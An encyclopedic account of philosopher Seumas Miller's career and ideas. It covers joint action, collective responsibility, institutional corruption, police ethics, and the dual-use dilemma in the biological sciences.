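# Seumas Miller: career and work of an applied philosopher at Charles Sturt, Delft and Oxford

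## Early philosophy and the theory of joint action, to 2001

Seumas Miller is a philosopher based in Australia who works on joint action (what people do together to reach a shared end), on social institutions, and on the ethics of policing, war, security and technology. He began by asking what it is for several people to do one thing together, and answered that only the individuals act. This answer roughly explains how he came to work on security and weapons. If it is correct, a police raid or an air strike consists of what particular officers, pilots and analysts did toward a common result, and judging whether it was right means asking about those people and their roles.

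Miller, professor of philosophy at Charles Sturt University in Australia, has a PhD, according to his staff profile there, *Seumas Miller*. The author note to Miller and Bossomaier's *Cybersecurity Ethics and Collective Responsibility* lists 22 books, some co-written, and more than 250 articles. Some of his earliest papers were about language. "Performatives" (1984) concerns utterances that bring about what they state, such as "I do" at a wedding, and "Rationalising conventions" followed in 1990. Saying "I do" marries two people only because enough others go along with the convention, which raises the question of what going along with it amounts to if there are only individuals, each doing their own part.

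In 1992 Miller also published *Re-thinking Theory*, a book about literary criticism written with Freadman. They criticised the schools that had reshaped literary studies, among them Althusserian Marxism, New Historicism and the poststructuralism of Derrida and Foucault. They traced the trouble with much of this work to three commitments. Theorists treated language as if it did not refer to anything outside itself, rejected any substantive account of the individual person, and would not judge books morally or aesthetically. These commitments support each other, because if a novel refers to nothing, and its author and readers are only effects of discourse, a moral judgment has little left to be about. Freadman and Miller proposed an alternative theory that restores reference, the individual and evaluation, with ethical discourse at its centre. They defended the individual as someone who acts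 for reasons and can be judged by others for doing so, and such individuals are also the only agents in Miller's theory of joint action.

### Collective ends

Miller worked that theory out in two papers, "Joint action" (1992) and "Intentions, ends and joint action" (1995), and then in the book *Social Action: A Teleological Account* (2001). The account is "teleological" because it explains action in terms of people's ends. The book's chapter "Joint Action" uses the examples of two people dancing, tradespeople building a house, and robbers burgling one.

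The central notion is the collective end, a kind of individual end that each participant has. It is collective because the same state of affairs would realise everyone's end, and because all or most of the participants must act to bring that state of affairs about. Miller (2018), in *Joint Epistemic Action*, gives the conditions for a joint action concisely. They are easiest to see in his example of two people, here called Ann and Ben, lifting a table.

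Ann intentionally lifts her side of the table and Ben intentionally lifts his, and both have as their end that this particular table be off the floor. If Ann wanted one table raised and Ben wanted a different one raised next door, they would want the same sort of thing, but they would have no collective end because different states of affairs would satisfy them. Their actions also depend on each other. Ann lifts because she believes, or at least hopes, that Ben will lift too, since a table raised on one side merely tips. Their ends are interdependent as well, because Ann cannot raise the table alone and so has raising it as an end only if Ben does too. Finally, all this is a matter of mutual true belief. Both have the end, Ann believes that they do, Ben believes that they do, Ann believes that Ben believes it, and so on.

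Miller's definition excludes some cooperation. If Ben holds up a corner because Ann asked him to, without knowing what she is trying to do, he has helped her but does not share her end, so for Miller they have not performed a joint action.

On Miller's account, participants in a joint action have intentions about their own actions and only beliefs about everyone else's, apart from special cases such as a superior giving an order. Ann therefore need not intend that Ben lift. Miller disagrees here with the American philosopher Michael Bratman, whose account of shared activity is probably the nearest rival to his. On Bratman's account, each of two house painters intends that *we* paint the house, and so intends the other's painting as well as his own. Miller finds this odd because neither painter controls the other's painting.

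Miller speaks of ends rather than simply of shared intentions because, he argues, a person can have either an end or an intention without the other. A man who raises his arm for no reason intends to raise it, but not as a means to any end. A poor marksman who fires at a distant clay pigeon has hitting it as his end, but Miller thinks he does not intend to hit it, since he fully expects to miss. In *The Big Stick*, a review of the 2001 book, Reinhardt gives the example of a farmer who keeps his farm going in the hope that his son and grandson will carry it on, though he is almost certain that the son will sell to a developer. The farmer has their farming as an end, but it would be wrong to say that he intends it.

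The distinction lets Miller count many ventures as joint actions even when people do their part while thinking it quite likely that the others will not. Reinhardt accepted the distinction, but he thought the law could ignore it with little harm in practice and treat a person who knowingly causes a death as intending that death.

### From two people to an organisation

Miller extends his account from simple joint actions, such as lifting a table, to the workings of an army by treating joint actions as parts of larger ones. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Social Institutions*, uses the example of a battle. The members of a mortar squad jointly operate the mortar, with the collective end of destroying the enemy's guns. Pilots jointly strafe enemy soldiers to give air cover, and infantrymen jointly advance to take and hold ground. These are level-one actions, performed by individual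 people. The destruction of the guns, the air cover and the holding of the ground are level-two "actions", which together make up a joint action whose collective end is the defeat of the enemy. Each is necessary for that end, and together they are sufficient. Miller puts the level-two "actions" in quotation marks because a squad does something only in the sense that its members do.

Many people in organisations do not care about the organisation's end and turn up because they are paid. Miller raised this difficulty himself in 2001, and Bratman pressed it again in 2022. Miller has some room to reply, because he allows a collective end to be implicit in what people do, or latent for long periods, without anyone having it in mind. A clerk who files papers correctly may have the end in that sense. But the more freely one ascribes latent ends, the harder it becomes to say what would count as lacking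 one, and the less the claim that each member has the end describes anyone's state of mind.

*Social Action* extends the same concepts to other parts of social life, first to conventions and social norms, then to organisations, institutions, collective rights and collective responsibility. Miller rejected the common view that a convention must be the solution to a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on. He gave a different account of social norms, in which people conform because they believe that they and others ought to, and he rejected the theory that they do so merely to escape disapproval. Reinhardt thought he had got this "pretty much right".

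### Gilbert, Searle and Tuomela

Other philosophers working on joint action in the same years thought that something irreducibly collective had to come in somewhere. They disagreed about where.

For Margaret Gilbert, joint action involves a joint commitment. People who do something together bind themselves as a body, none of them can cancel the commitment alone, and obligations follow from it. If two people are out walking together and one turns off without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Miller denies that joint action brings obligations just by being joint. Reinhardt describes two drivers, travelling in opposite directions, who find a fallen tree across the highway, take an end each, and move it. The case meets all of Miller's conditions for joint action, but it is not obvious that either driver has promised the other anything.

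In his 2014 review of Raimo Tuomela's *Social Ontology* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Miller distinguished two senses of "commitment". It can mean a moral or near-moral obligation, or only that a person about to act is no longer open to revising the intention. He argued that a joint intention provides this firmness but not the obligation that Gilbert's followers need.

Gilbert has a reply. Suppose two people set out together for the top of a hill, and each privately gives up on reaching it. Gilbert thinks they still jointly intend to reach the top until one of them tells the other, although neither intends it any longer. If she is right, their joint intention cannot consist of a collection of individual ends. An individualist will want to say that only the duty to tell the other survives. Intuitions about the case differ, and it is hard to see what would settle it.

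John Searle is closer to Miller, since he too thinks that only individual people have minds. But he holds that some of their intentions have the form "we intend", which no combination of "I intend" and beliefs about other people is equivalent to. His best-known example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, is of people scattered about a park. In one version it starts to rain and they all run for the same shelter; in the other they perform an outdoor ballet with the same movements. Searle concludes that only the dancers have a we-intention. Miller's definition separates the two cases without one. Each person running from the rain has a separate end, to be dry, whereas a single performance realises every dancer's end.

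In *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, Miller (2005) calls primitive we-intentions "neither desirable nor necessary" and complains that Searle never explains what they are. This is essentially an argument from economy, and it succeeds only if collective ends cover all the cases.

Miller's longest quarrel was with Tuomela, a Finnish philosopher. Tuomela distinguished thinking in the "we-mode", as a member of a group and for the group's reasons, from thinking in the "I-mode", as a private person. A reviewer for E-International Relations illustrated this with a groundskeeper who may tend the garden because she likes gardening, because she wants to satisfy the community's aim of a beautiful street, or both. Tuomela also allowed for an intermediate mode, the "pro-group I-mode", in which somebody acts partly for the group but still as a private person.

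Miller attacked the intermediate category, the pro-group I-mode. He could not see what was private about a person's ends once they were interdependent with those of the others and everyone knew it. He also could not see what the we-mode adds. On his analysis, acting as a member of a group is acting on an end that each has interdependently with the others, and people in the pro-group I-mode already do that.

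The dispute is sharper over a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose Hi or Lo without consulting. Both do best if both choose Hi, less well if both choose Lo, and worst if they fail to match. Hi is obviously the right choice, but a player who asks only which choice is best given the other's cannot reach that answer, because Lo is the best reply to Lo. Tuomela's solution was to let the players reason as a group, "We should bring about Hi-Hi, so I do my part." Miller agreed with nearly all of this, but he thought the reasoning, though collective in content, could be done by an individual who has Hi-Hi as his or her own end and knows that the other player can choose Hi too.

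The difference is small in some ways. Miller calls himself a relational individualist and accepts that people can value irreducibly collective goods, such as fraternity, for their own sake, but he rejects ascribing mental states to groups. He also had a moral objection to Tuomela's pure we-mode, in which members set private desires aside so completely that defecting is no longer an option. Miller thought this threatened individual autonomy.

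Tuomela also wanted to avoid mysterious group minds, and in *Response to Michael Schmitz's paper* he described a group agent as at bottom a structure of positions with tasks and rights attached. He also answered Miller's review, complaining that Miller had "incorrectly and confusingly" taken his we-intentions and joint intentions for intentions of the group. Miller (2023) returned to the argument in *Joint actions*, concluding that a strictly individualist account is preferable because Tuomela cannot satisfactorily separate the we-mode from the pro-group I-mode, which is a form of I-mode. In the notes, he replied to Tuomela's complaint that if joint intentions are attitudes of the members, they are individualist already. That seems fair as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on Miller's analysis of acting as a member, and a reader who finds that analysis too thin will not be persuaded by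 the rest.

### The tenure committee

Individualists have more trouble with voting. David Copp, and later Christian List and Philip Pettit, argued from cases in which a group reaches a verdict that its members' own views do not seem to support. In Miller's version, a university requires excellence in research, teaching and service for tenure, and three academics, A, B and C, must decide whether a candidate called Borderline is excellent in each. Their opinions might be as follows.

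| | Research | Teaching | Service | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the three committee members vote directly on tenure, they unanimously reject Borderline. If they vote on each area separately, Borderline passes each test by two to one and gets tenure, although none of them believes Borderline deserves it. Collectivists infer that the committee has its own judgment, reached by a collective reason that can conflict with every member's individual reason.

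Miller replies that the committee's decision involves only voting and ordinary inference, neither of which requires a group mind. He had already argued that people who vote for a losing candidate still share a collective end with the winner's supporters, namely that whoever gets the most votes wins. The committee members likewise want the procedure's result to stand, and they can want this even when none of them would have picked that result. Each academic also draws the conclusion from the premises in his or her own head, whether the premises are personal opinions or come from the vote. Miller similarly rejects the charge that only the committee itself could be to blame for a wrong done to Borderline, arguing that the members are jointly responsible, though not necessarily culpable.

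This explains how the committee reaches its verdict without a collective reasoner. It is less clear whether it explains what it means for the committee to *hold* that Borderline is excellent in all three areas when none of its members does. List and Pettit's case for group agents depends on the fact that a committee has to abide by such verdicts and keep them consistent with its later ones, and Miller's two processes cover only a single meeting.

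### Charles Sturt University, 1994 to 1999

Miller became foundation professor of philosophy at Charles Sturt University in 1994, according to both the university's member profile *Seumas Miller* and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. He took up the post, which he has kept longer than any other, between his first and second papers on joint action. He also headed the university's School of Humanities and Social Sciences from 1994 to 1999. His book *Social Action*, published in 2001, gives his address as the university's campus at Bathurst, New South Wales.

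## The Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics and the ethics of institutions, from 2000

In 2000 the Australian Research Council began funding the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics (CAPPE), a Special Research Centre in applied philosophy, which uses philosophical analysis to address practical questions such as when police may use force. Miller was its foundation director and ran it until 2007. Charles Sturt University hosted the centre in partnership with the Australian National University and the University of Melbourne. The centre described itself as "the world's largest concentration of applied philosophers" (*Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics (CAPPE)*, ANU Press).

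C. A. J. Coady, a philosopher known for his work on testimony and political violence, had founded the Centre for Philosophy and Public Issues in Melbourne in 1990, and it became part of CAPPE. Coady served as deputy director and headed the Melbourne division. Tom Campbell, a Scottish philosopher of law and former dean of law at the Australian National University, directed the Charles Sturt division. The SourceWatch wiki page *Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics* lists Jeanette Kennett as a deputy director at the Australian National University. It also lists Michael Kirby, a High Court judge, and the head of the federal health department among the centre's board and officers, which fits the centre's aim of bringing philosophers together with policymakers.

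Miller held a second chair, in philosophy at the Australian National University (ANU), from 2003 to 2011, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. After stepping down as CAPPE's director, he stayed with the centre as a professorial research fellow at Charles Sturt University, a post he kept after leaving the ANU chair. The centre's books with ANU Press between 2010 and 2013 covered biological weapons, dual-use science, professional standards in information technology, and surveillance. Miller co-wrote the surveillance book, *Security and Privacy*, with lead author John Kleinig and three others. They looked for standards on data mining and profiling that liberal democracies could share, using the disagreements between the United States and the European Union as their main case.

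### What institutions are for

Miller's theory of joint action explained how many people can pursue one end, but it applied to a gang of burglars as well as to a hospital. He also needed an account of which ends are worth having and what people owe each other in pursuing them. Miller (2003) argued in *Institutions, Collective Goods and Moral Rights* that the defining purpose of a social institution is to provide collective goods, and that participants have moral rights to those goods. *The Moral Foundations of Social Institutions* (2010) sets out the theory in full. Its later chapters apply it to the professions, welfare agencies, universities, the police, business, the media and government.

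Miller uses "collective good" as a technical term for a good that meets three conditions: people in an organisation produce it jointly, it ought to be available to the whole community because it is desirable, and the whole community has a joint moral right to it. Examples include food supplies, schooling and physical security.

Miller argues that people's needs for food and protection give them rights, which no individual in a modern society can satisfy alone. Its members therefore have a collective responsibility to set up and maintain organisations that can satisfy those rights. Anyone who takes a role in such an organisation takes on a share of that work, along with whatever powers it requires.

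Rights also arise among the producers. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Miller describes a car factory whose managers and workers have a joint right to be paid from the sales because they made the cars together. The right is joint in that if one of them has it, then, other things being equal, so do the rest. Miller thinks they have this right apart from any contract, though a contract can settle the size of each share.

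This puts morality before institutional rules, roughly the reverse of John Searle's view. For Searle, people create an institutional role by collectively accepting a rule that someone counts as, say, a surgeon. The rights and duties of surgeons come with that rule, much as a bishop's powers come with the rules of chess. Miller replies that surgery is more like driving a car. People could cut and stitch bodies before anyone licensed them to, and a skilled surgeon who transplants hearts where the law forbids it is still doing surgery. Patients' need for new hearts largely justifies the right to operate.

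He makes a similar point about money. Searle and Raimo Tuomela say that squirrel pelts become money only when people collectively accept them as money. Miller thinks regular use in exchange is enough, and that someone whose pelt is refused may be disappointed but has not had a right violated. A system of official money with enforceable rights is more stable, but pelts can be money without one.

Searle objects to the whole approach on the grounds that the concept of a right may make no sense outside institutions. Miller can partly answer this with the example of the transplant surgeon, because the patient's claim to help does not seem to depend on a licensing board. He also accepts that some rights and duties arise only once there are institutions. But if many of the important rights are of that kind, then the rights that exist before institutions support less of his theory than he suggests.

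In his chapter on universities, Miller tries to derive specific rights and duties from the institution's purposes. Alexa Forrester, reviewing *The Moral Foundations of Social Institutions* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, reports that he gives the university two purposes, to institutionalise the pursuit of knowledge and to embody a right to free inquiry. On his account, scholars therefore need autonomy, and administrators who trade it for revenue commit a specific wrong. Scholars must also keep up with their fields, and those who can no longer do rigorous work ought to resign.

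Forrester was less happy with the chapter on business. Miller regards profit as only the proximate end of a corporation, with some collective good as its ultimate end, and he says that people who think otherwise have confused the two. Forrester points out that some defenders of free markets believe unregulated markets deliver collective goods more efficiently, and Miller can fairly reply that this is an empirical question. Others believe that free markets are more just even when they deliver less, because they let each person decide whether their work will serve a collective good. This second group rejects his ultimate end rather than confusing it with the proximate one, and Forrester thinks he owed them an argument.

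The theory contains the start of a reply. If people have a right to food, then feeding them is a duty, and a government that steers farms and supermarkets towards doing so is holding them to that duty rather than forcing them to be generous. But this reply works only for goods that people need, and corporations sell many other things.

Another old difficulty is whether the people in an institution have its purpose as their own end. The philosopher Roy Bhaskar observed that people do not marry in order to reproduce the nuclear family, or go to work in order to reproduce capitalism. Miller again appeals to implicit and latent ends. Owners and managers who train their successors, keep up their dealings with other firms and vote for a market-oriented party arguably do have the end of maintaining the market system. This is plausible for the managers he describes, but other philosophers have objected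 that it is much less plausible for a couple who marry for the tax benefits, or in their eighties. It might be better to say that an institution's purpose is what it *ought* to be for, and to leave open how many of its members share it. But the moral theory would then be largely independent of the theory of joint action that Miller built it on.

### The police

Miller has written more about the police than about any other institution, and the theory has specific implications for policing. According to the summary of his book on police corruption on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the main purpose of policing is to protect legally enshrined moral rights.

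Both halves of that phrase limit the purpose of the police. An officer who enforces a racial segregation statute is enforcing the law, but on Miller's account is not doing the job well, because the statute protects nobody's moral rights. Nor should officers pursue every moral wrong. Breaking a promise to a friend may wrong the friend, but in most cases no law makes it a police matter.

The powers of the role follow from the same purpose. Police officers may stop and arrest people, which other citizens mostly may not do, because they could not protect anyone's rights without such powers. But suspects also have legally enshrined moral rights, so an officer who fabricates evidence against a man he believes to be guilty violates the kind of rights he is there to protect.

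In *Institutional Corruption* (2017), Miller discusses the harder case of undercover officers who lie to members of the Triads in Hong Kong. He holds that lying is wrong in itself but can be justified, all things considered, if the alternative is to let the crimes continue. *Investigative Ethics* (2014) deals with such problems at length, including entrapment, the use of informants and the questioning of suspects. It followed *Ethical Issues in Policing* (2005). Miller treated the use of deadly force separately in *Shooting to Kill* (2016).

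In her 2018 review *Institutional Corruption* in *Philosophy in Review*, Heather Stewart doubted that all readers would accept Miller's starting point that police forces and armies are legitimate institutions with good aims, or would think it desirable to put offenders through the existing criminal justice system, though she did not endorse the sceptical view herself. Miller could reply that his account is normative, so a police service that routinely violates people's rights fails his own standard. This seems right, but it does not establish that any actual police service meets that standard, or that reforming a bad one is better than replacing it with something else.

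### Who is to blame when a group does wrong

When people blame "the police" for a failed operation, it is not obvious whom they mean. Collectivists hold that an organisation can itself be morally responsible, over and above anyone in it. Mäkelä's Helsinki dissertation, *Collective Responsibility* (2013), which includes a paper written with Miller, sets out the main argument for this view. On this argument, only agents can be morally responsible, and some organisations are agents because they have beliefs, form intentions and act on them. Those organisations can therefore be responsible in their own right, whatever is true of their members.

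Collectivists can point out that a club can outlive all its original members, so a statement about the club does not seem to reduce to statements about a fixed list of people. Groups can also do things that individuals cannot, such as disband. Philip Pettit holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is which, and has enough control to act on that judgment. He thinks a suitably organised group can meet these conditions.

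In *The collectivist approach to collective moral responsibility* (2005), Miller and Mäkelä criticised Pettit and two other collectivists, Margaret Gilbert and Russell Hardin. Miller and Mäkelä hold that each member is individually responsible for the outcome of a joint action, but jointly with the others. Miller developed this individualist account in *Collective Moral Responsibility* (2006).

If one burglar keeps watch in the street while another empties the safe, then on an account like this the lookout is responsible for the theft, and not merely for standing in the street, because the theft was the burglars' collective end. H. D. Lewis complained in 1948, in the aftermath of the Nuremberg trials, that collective responsibility means blaming people for what somebody else did. An account like this deals with that complaint because the lookout is responsible for a result that he himself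 was trying to bring about.

Miller had already argued that a committee's surprising verdict does not show that it has a mind. He gives a related answer to Brian Epstein on how a group's actions depend on its members. Christian List and Pettit hold that what a group's members do fixes what the group does. Epstein objects that when the United States Supreme Court issues an opinion, its action depends on more than the justices' votes, because other people wrote the Constitution that gives those votes their force. Miller accepts this, but he says it shows only that the justices' actions depend on those of other individuals, such as the framers. Epstein's puzzle arises only for those who already think that the court acts. This is a good defence of individualism, but it gives a collectivist no independent reason to stop regarding the court as an agent.

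The most direct challenge comes from David Copp, who looks for cases in which a group deserves blame but none of its members does. In one, a prime minister releases a political prisoner to save his own life. Copp says that the government had an obligation not to release the prisoner and has no excuse, whereas the prime minister is excused because he feared for his life. Miller agrees that the man may be excused. But he argues that, *as prime minister*, the man had the same all-things-considered obligation as the government, so no obligation here belongs to the government alone.

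Forrester finds this puzzling, with some reason. An obligation "all things considered" is supposed to be what remains after everything has been weighed, including the man's life, so it is odd to assign one to a person only as an office-holder. She also asks what could excuse someone from an obligation that already takes everything into account. If the answer is that fear overwhelmed him, it is unclear whether he had the obligation at that moment, and whether fear could overwhelm a government at all. Her second worry applies to Copp as much as to Miller, so the case probably does not settle much for either.

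Cases without any single decision-maker may be worse for Miller's view. Hundreds of officials might each apply a new immigration rule sensibly, given what they know, and together strip many lawful residents of their rights. If each official is blameless, or nearly so, their joint responsibility may be much less than the harm seems to call for. Miller can look for someone who should have checked the rule's effects, and often there will be one. If there isn't, he has to say that nobody was much to blame for a terrible outcome.

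Mäkelä later defended an individualist conclusion with a different argument. He argued that even if some groups are agents, it would be unfair to hold them responsible, because the way they are made up leaves them without the control over their own actions that responsibility requires. This argument concedes more to collectivists than Miller does, and it has the advantage of not depending on a particular analysis of joint action.

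### Corruption and integrity systems

*Institutional Corruption* brings the two theories together, since on Miller's view corruption damages an institution's purpose and somebody is usually responsible for the damage. The political theorist Dennis Thompson summarises the definition in *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (2018). An act is institutionally corrupt if it tends to undermine the institution's purpose or processes, or to spoil the character of someone with a role in it, and if the person who does it intended or foresaw this effect, or could at least have avoided contributing to it.

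One of Miller's examples is the manipulation of LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, a benchmark that lenders used to calculate interest on trillions of dollars of loans. Traders at several leading banks cooperated to shift it. This was apparently not unlawful before 2012, but Miller counts it as corrupt because the traders undermined a legitimate market process. Since they acted together, they would be jointly responsible. Bribery can also be corrupt but lawful, as it was when American companies used it to win foreign contracts before 1977. A serious crime, in turn, need not be corrupt. A man who kills his wife in a rage does something far worse than many corrupt acts without corrupting any institution.

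The requirement that somebody be responsible has attracted the most criticism. If a court system declines over several decades because its funding slowly shrinks, and nobody notices or could be held to account, Miller calls this "corrosion", not corruption. Thompson thinks this distinction misses what is particular to institutional corruption. His main example is American campaign finance. Legislators have to raise money, and helping constituents is part of their job, so a legislator can do both openly and in good faith while the system as a whole gives donors improper access. Thompson wants to call that corrupt even if nobody has a corrupt motive.

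Thompson somewhat overstates the difference when he says that Miller requires a corrupt motive. By his own summary of Miller's view, it is enough that a person could have avoided contributing to the corruption. Miller treats the campaign finance system as corrupt and holds that legislators who could jointly change it but do not are partly responsible, even if they are otherwise honest. It remains in dispute whether a legislator who cannot change the system alone, and who would lose office by refusing donations, could really have avoided contributing to the corruption. Thompson can apply his test without settling that question, though Miller's has the advantage of identifying particular people who ought to do something about the corruption.

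Forrester raised a different doubt about the definition as it stood in the 2010 book. Miller counts a citizen who breaks into an election office and falsifies the roll as corrupt, because being a citizen is an institutional role. She was inclined to call this only a crime, because the intruder abuses no privilege that an institution gave him. The example suggests that Miller's definition relies heavily on a broad notion of a role, since nearly everyone is a citizen of somewhere.

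Miller's remedy for corruption is what he calls an integrity system, a set of arrangements that keep an institution's members working toward its purpose. He wants institutions to combine reactive measures, such as investigating complaints, with preventive ones, such as ethics training. Investigation alone has a poor record in policing. In a 2010 article listed at PhilPeople, he noted that commissions of inquiry in the United States and Australia had repeatedly found major defects in how police investigated their own misconduct.

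Prevention matters to Miller because he thinks corruption spreads where social norms are weak. He says it is favoured by sharp conflict between factions, unjust inequality, and confusion about what an institution is for. Before the 2008 financial crisis, he says, many bankers lost sight of a basic purpose of their institution, keeping depositors' money secure.

His best evidence that norms have some force comes from a royal commission into the New South Wales police in the mid-1990s. Officers had taken bribes, dealt in drugs and sold child pornography. Miller reports that many were visibly and deeply ashamed when the commission played recordings of them doing so, and he takes this to show that they had broken a norm they accepted. But accepting the norm had not stopped them, and the shame came only once other people were watching.

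## Dual-use science, technology design and counter-terrorism, 2007 to 2021

In 2006 Miller took up the problem of well-intentioned scientists whose work could help others kill large numbers of people. He and Michael Selgelid, a colleague at CAPPE, wrote a report on it for the National Security Science and Technology Unit of Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. They published the report as a long journal article, *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007), and then as a short book with the same title (2008).

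Their main example is mousepox. Australian scientists trying to develop an infectious contraceptive to control plagues of mice spliced a gene that helps regulate the immune system into a mild mousepox virus. The new virus killed even vaccinated and naturally resistant mice. The scientists published this result in 2001. They had used a textbook technique, and the same change might allow smallpox to overcome vaccination. A terrorist would still have to obtain the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two laboratories.

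Miller and Selgelid identify eleven kinds of "experiments of concern". They took seven from a 2004 report by the United States National Research Council: experiments that would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more virulent or more transmissible, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. They added genetic sequencing and synthesis of pathogens, attempts to revive past pathogens, and any experiment with smallpox.

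They do not propose banning everything on the list. They start from a presumption in favour of research, because they regard knowledge and free inquiry as good in themselves. But they think research aimed at stockpiling or using biological weapons is wrong, mainly because weapons of mass destruction inevitably target civilians.

Defensive research is harder to judge. To protect people against a germ weapon, scientists need to know how the germ evades the immune system and how an enemy might spread it. An enemy needs the same knowledge to use the weapon. In early 2001 an American biodefence programme, Project Jefferson, produced vaccine-resistant anthrax to reproduce published Russian results. The Biological Weapons Convention permits protective work but provides no international body to verify what laboratories do.

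### Who should decide

Miller and Selgelid compare five options for regulating dual-use research. The table shows the arrangements for universities. Under the second and third options, companies and government laboratories would make their own decisions about research and publication.

| Option | Who permits the research | Who decides on publication | Licences, staff checks and compulsory training |
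|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientists' autonomy | Individual scientists | Scientists and editors | No |
| 2. Institutional control | University biosafety committees | Scientists and editors | No |
| 3. Institutional and governmental control | University biosafety committees | Scientists and editors | Yes |
| 4. Independent authority | Committees, which the authority can overrule | The authority | Yes |
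| 5. Government control | Committees, which the government can overrule | The government | Yes |

They reject the first option partly because scientists have sometimes behaved very badly when left to themselves, as in the Tuskegee syphilis study. They also argue that even conscientious scientists lack the knowledge to decide well. The editors who published the mousepox paper could judge the virology, but not whether anyone could get smallpox from old Soviet weapons stocks, because that intelligence was classified. Scientists also need publications for their careers, which gives them a reason to underestimate the danger.

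The second option would add safety rules and voluntary education, but without licences or staff checks, dangerous equipment and samples would remain too easy to obtain. Miller and Selgelid expect governments to overvalue security and extend their own control under the fifth option. A government might also want dual-use research to go ahead while keeping the findings secret.

Miller and Selgelid found no decisive reason to prefer either of the remaining options, the third and fourth, and asked for more detailed designs of both. This is a little surprising, since the two options differ in who decides on publication, and their argument against the first option was largely about that. They conceded that under the third option the mousepox editors would have had more training but still no access to the classified information.

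An independent authority, however, would rule on publication only after the work was done. Scientists might avoid a whole field, even an important one, for fear of spending years on results they could never publish. This problem would be more serious the more often the authority refused permission.

### Dual use as a shared responsibility

Miller and Selgelid returned to the subject with Koos van der Bruggen in a 2011 report for the Dutch Research Council. In *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Miller (2018) extended the argument from biology to the chemical industry, the nuclear industry and computing. He wrote the chemical chapter with Jonas Feltes, the nuclear chapter with Behnam Taebi and the computing chapter with Terry Bossomaier.

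Miller needed a definition of dual use that covered all these fields without covering everything. Farmers use machetes, and so did the killers in the Rwandan genocide, but nobody wants to regulate machetes as dual-use technology. Restricting the term to weapons of mass destruction would be too narrow, because a scientist can make a virus more transmissible without turning it into a weapon. As a first attempt, Miller therefore prefers to count research as dual use if it can be used both for good and for harm, where the harmful use either involves weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction, or aims at large-scale harm. This definition may not exclude machetes, since genocide is large-scale harm.

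He also defends the unpopular conclusion that if some knowledge is dangerous enough, there ought to be a degree of collective ignorance of it, at least among the general public. Nobody can bring this about alone, because if one laboratory withholds a method and another publishes it, the first loses the credit and the method still becomes public. Miller therefore treats dual use as a collective moral responsibility. He holds that scientists and others ought to cooperate to avert the harm or reduce the risk, even where no law requires it.

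Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, examines "scientific isolationism", which would relieve scientists of much of this responsibility. It is roughly the view that people may make scientific decisions without morally appraising the likely uses of the knowledge. A defender could use Miller's argument against him. If scientists are badly placed to judge how terrorists might use a result, perhaps they should do the science and leave the moral appraisal to people with security clearances.

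Miller can answer that scientists need not judge alone. A virologist who cannot estimate the chance of an attack can still recognise that a result belongs on the list and refer it to a committee for a second opinion from somebody who knows about weapons. This duty is fairly modest, and it depends on the committee having better information than she does.

*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, treats Miller and Selgelid's definition as typical of a wider change in policy. Earlier controls focused on the spread of materials and technologies, whereas the newer approach focuses on the danger of the research itself. The change matters because a published method is of little use to someone who lacks the skill to carry it out. Miller and Selgelid mentioned this obstacle but expected it to shrink.

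### Delft, Oxford and the turn to design

Miller had begun working in the Netherlands by the time the 2008 book came out. According to the Dutch technical universities' joint centre for ethics and technology, now called 4TU.Ethics, he joined it in June 2008 and divided his research time equally between it and CAPPE until 2011. In the Netherlands he was based at Delft University of Technology.

The Oxford post came later, probably in connection with his European grant on terrorism. Charles Sturt University's *How to fight terrorism and not turn evil*, which announced the grant in July 2015, lists only his posts at Charles Sturt and Delft. The author note to his 2016 book *Shooting to Kill*, reproduced by the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, also lists a post at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

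Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher of technology at Delft, was the Dutch centre's founding scientific director. He, Miller and the political philosopher Thomas Pogge edited *Designing in ethics* (2017), which argues that people now do much of their good and harm through institutions and technology, so ethics has to become part of how they design both. In their introduction, the editors complain that applied philosophers too often deduced a prescription from a general theory and had no effect on the world.

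A hospital, for example, can tell its nurses to respect patients' privacy, or it can build a records system that opens only the files of a nurse's own patients and logs every search. The second approach does not depend on each nurse remembering the rule, but somebody has to decide in advance how the system should handle an unconscious stranger's file. People who design a value into a system have to settle such conflicts early, and they still need a way to decide how to settle them.

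Miller's own chapter in *Designing in Ethics* is about an anti-corruption system for police organisations. The book's approach was a fairly small step for him, since he already held that institutions have moral purposes and that their members should arrange them to serve those purposes. In his review, Paulo wondered whether the book presented a new development in ethics or a mixed bag of applied ethics and political philosophy about institutions. The second description is probably closer to Miller's contribution.

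### Police, soldiers and killing

In *Shooting to Kill* (2016), Miller applies the same way of thinking to the use of lethal force by police officers and soldiers. He thinks that whether their killing is justified depends on their roles as well as on self-defence and the defence of others. According to PhilPeople's summary of the book, this view relies on his account of what institutions are for.

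The police exist to protect people's rights, including a suspect's, so officers who find an armed robber asleep in his car should arrest him. They may shoot only if he leaves them no other way to protect people. Soldiers have the collective end of defeating an enemy force. In a just war they may attack a camp of sleeping enemy soldiers without first trying to arrest anyone, because those soldiers belong to a force that will go on fighting. Soldiers may also, within limits, carry out an attack that they expect to kill some civilians, whereas police officers could hardly storm a bank if they expected to kill bystanders.

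The role can bring duties as well as permissions. A passer-by who sees a gunman may reasonably run away, but an armed officer has taken on the job of stopping him.

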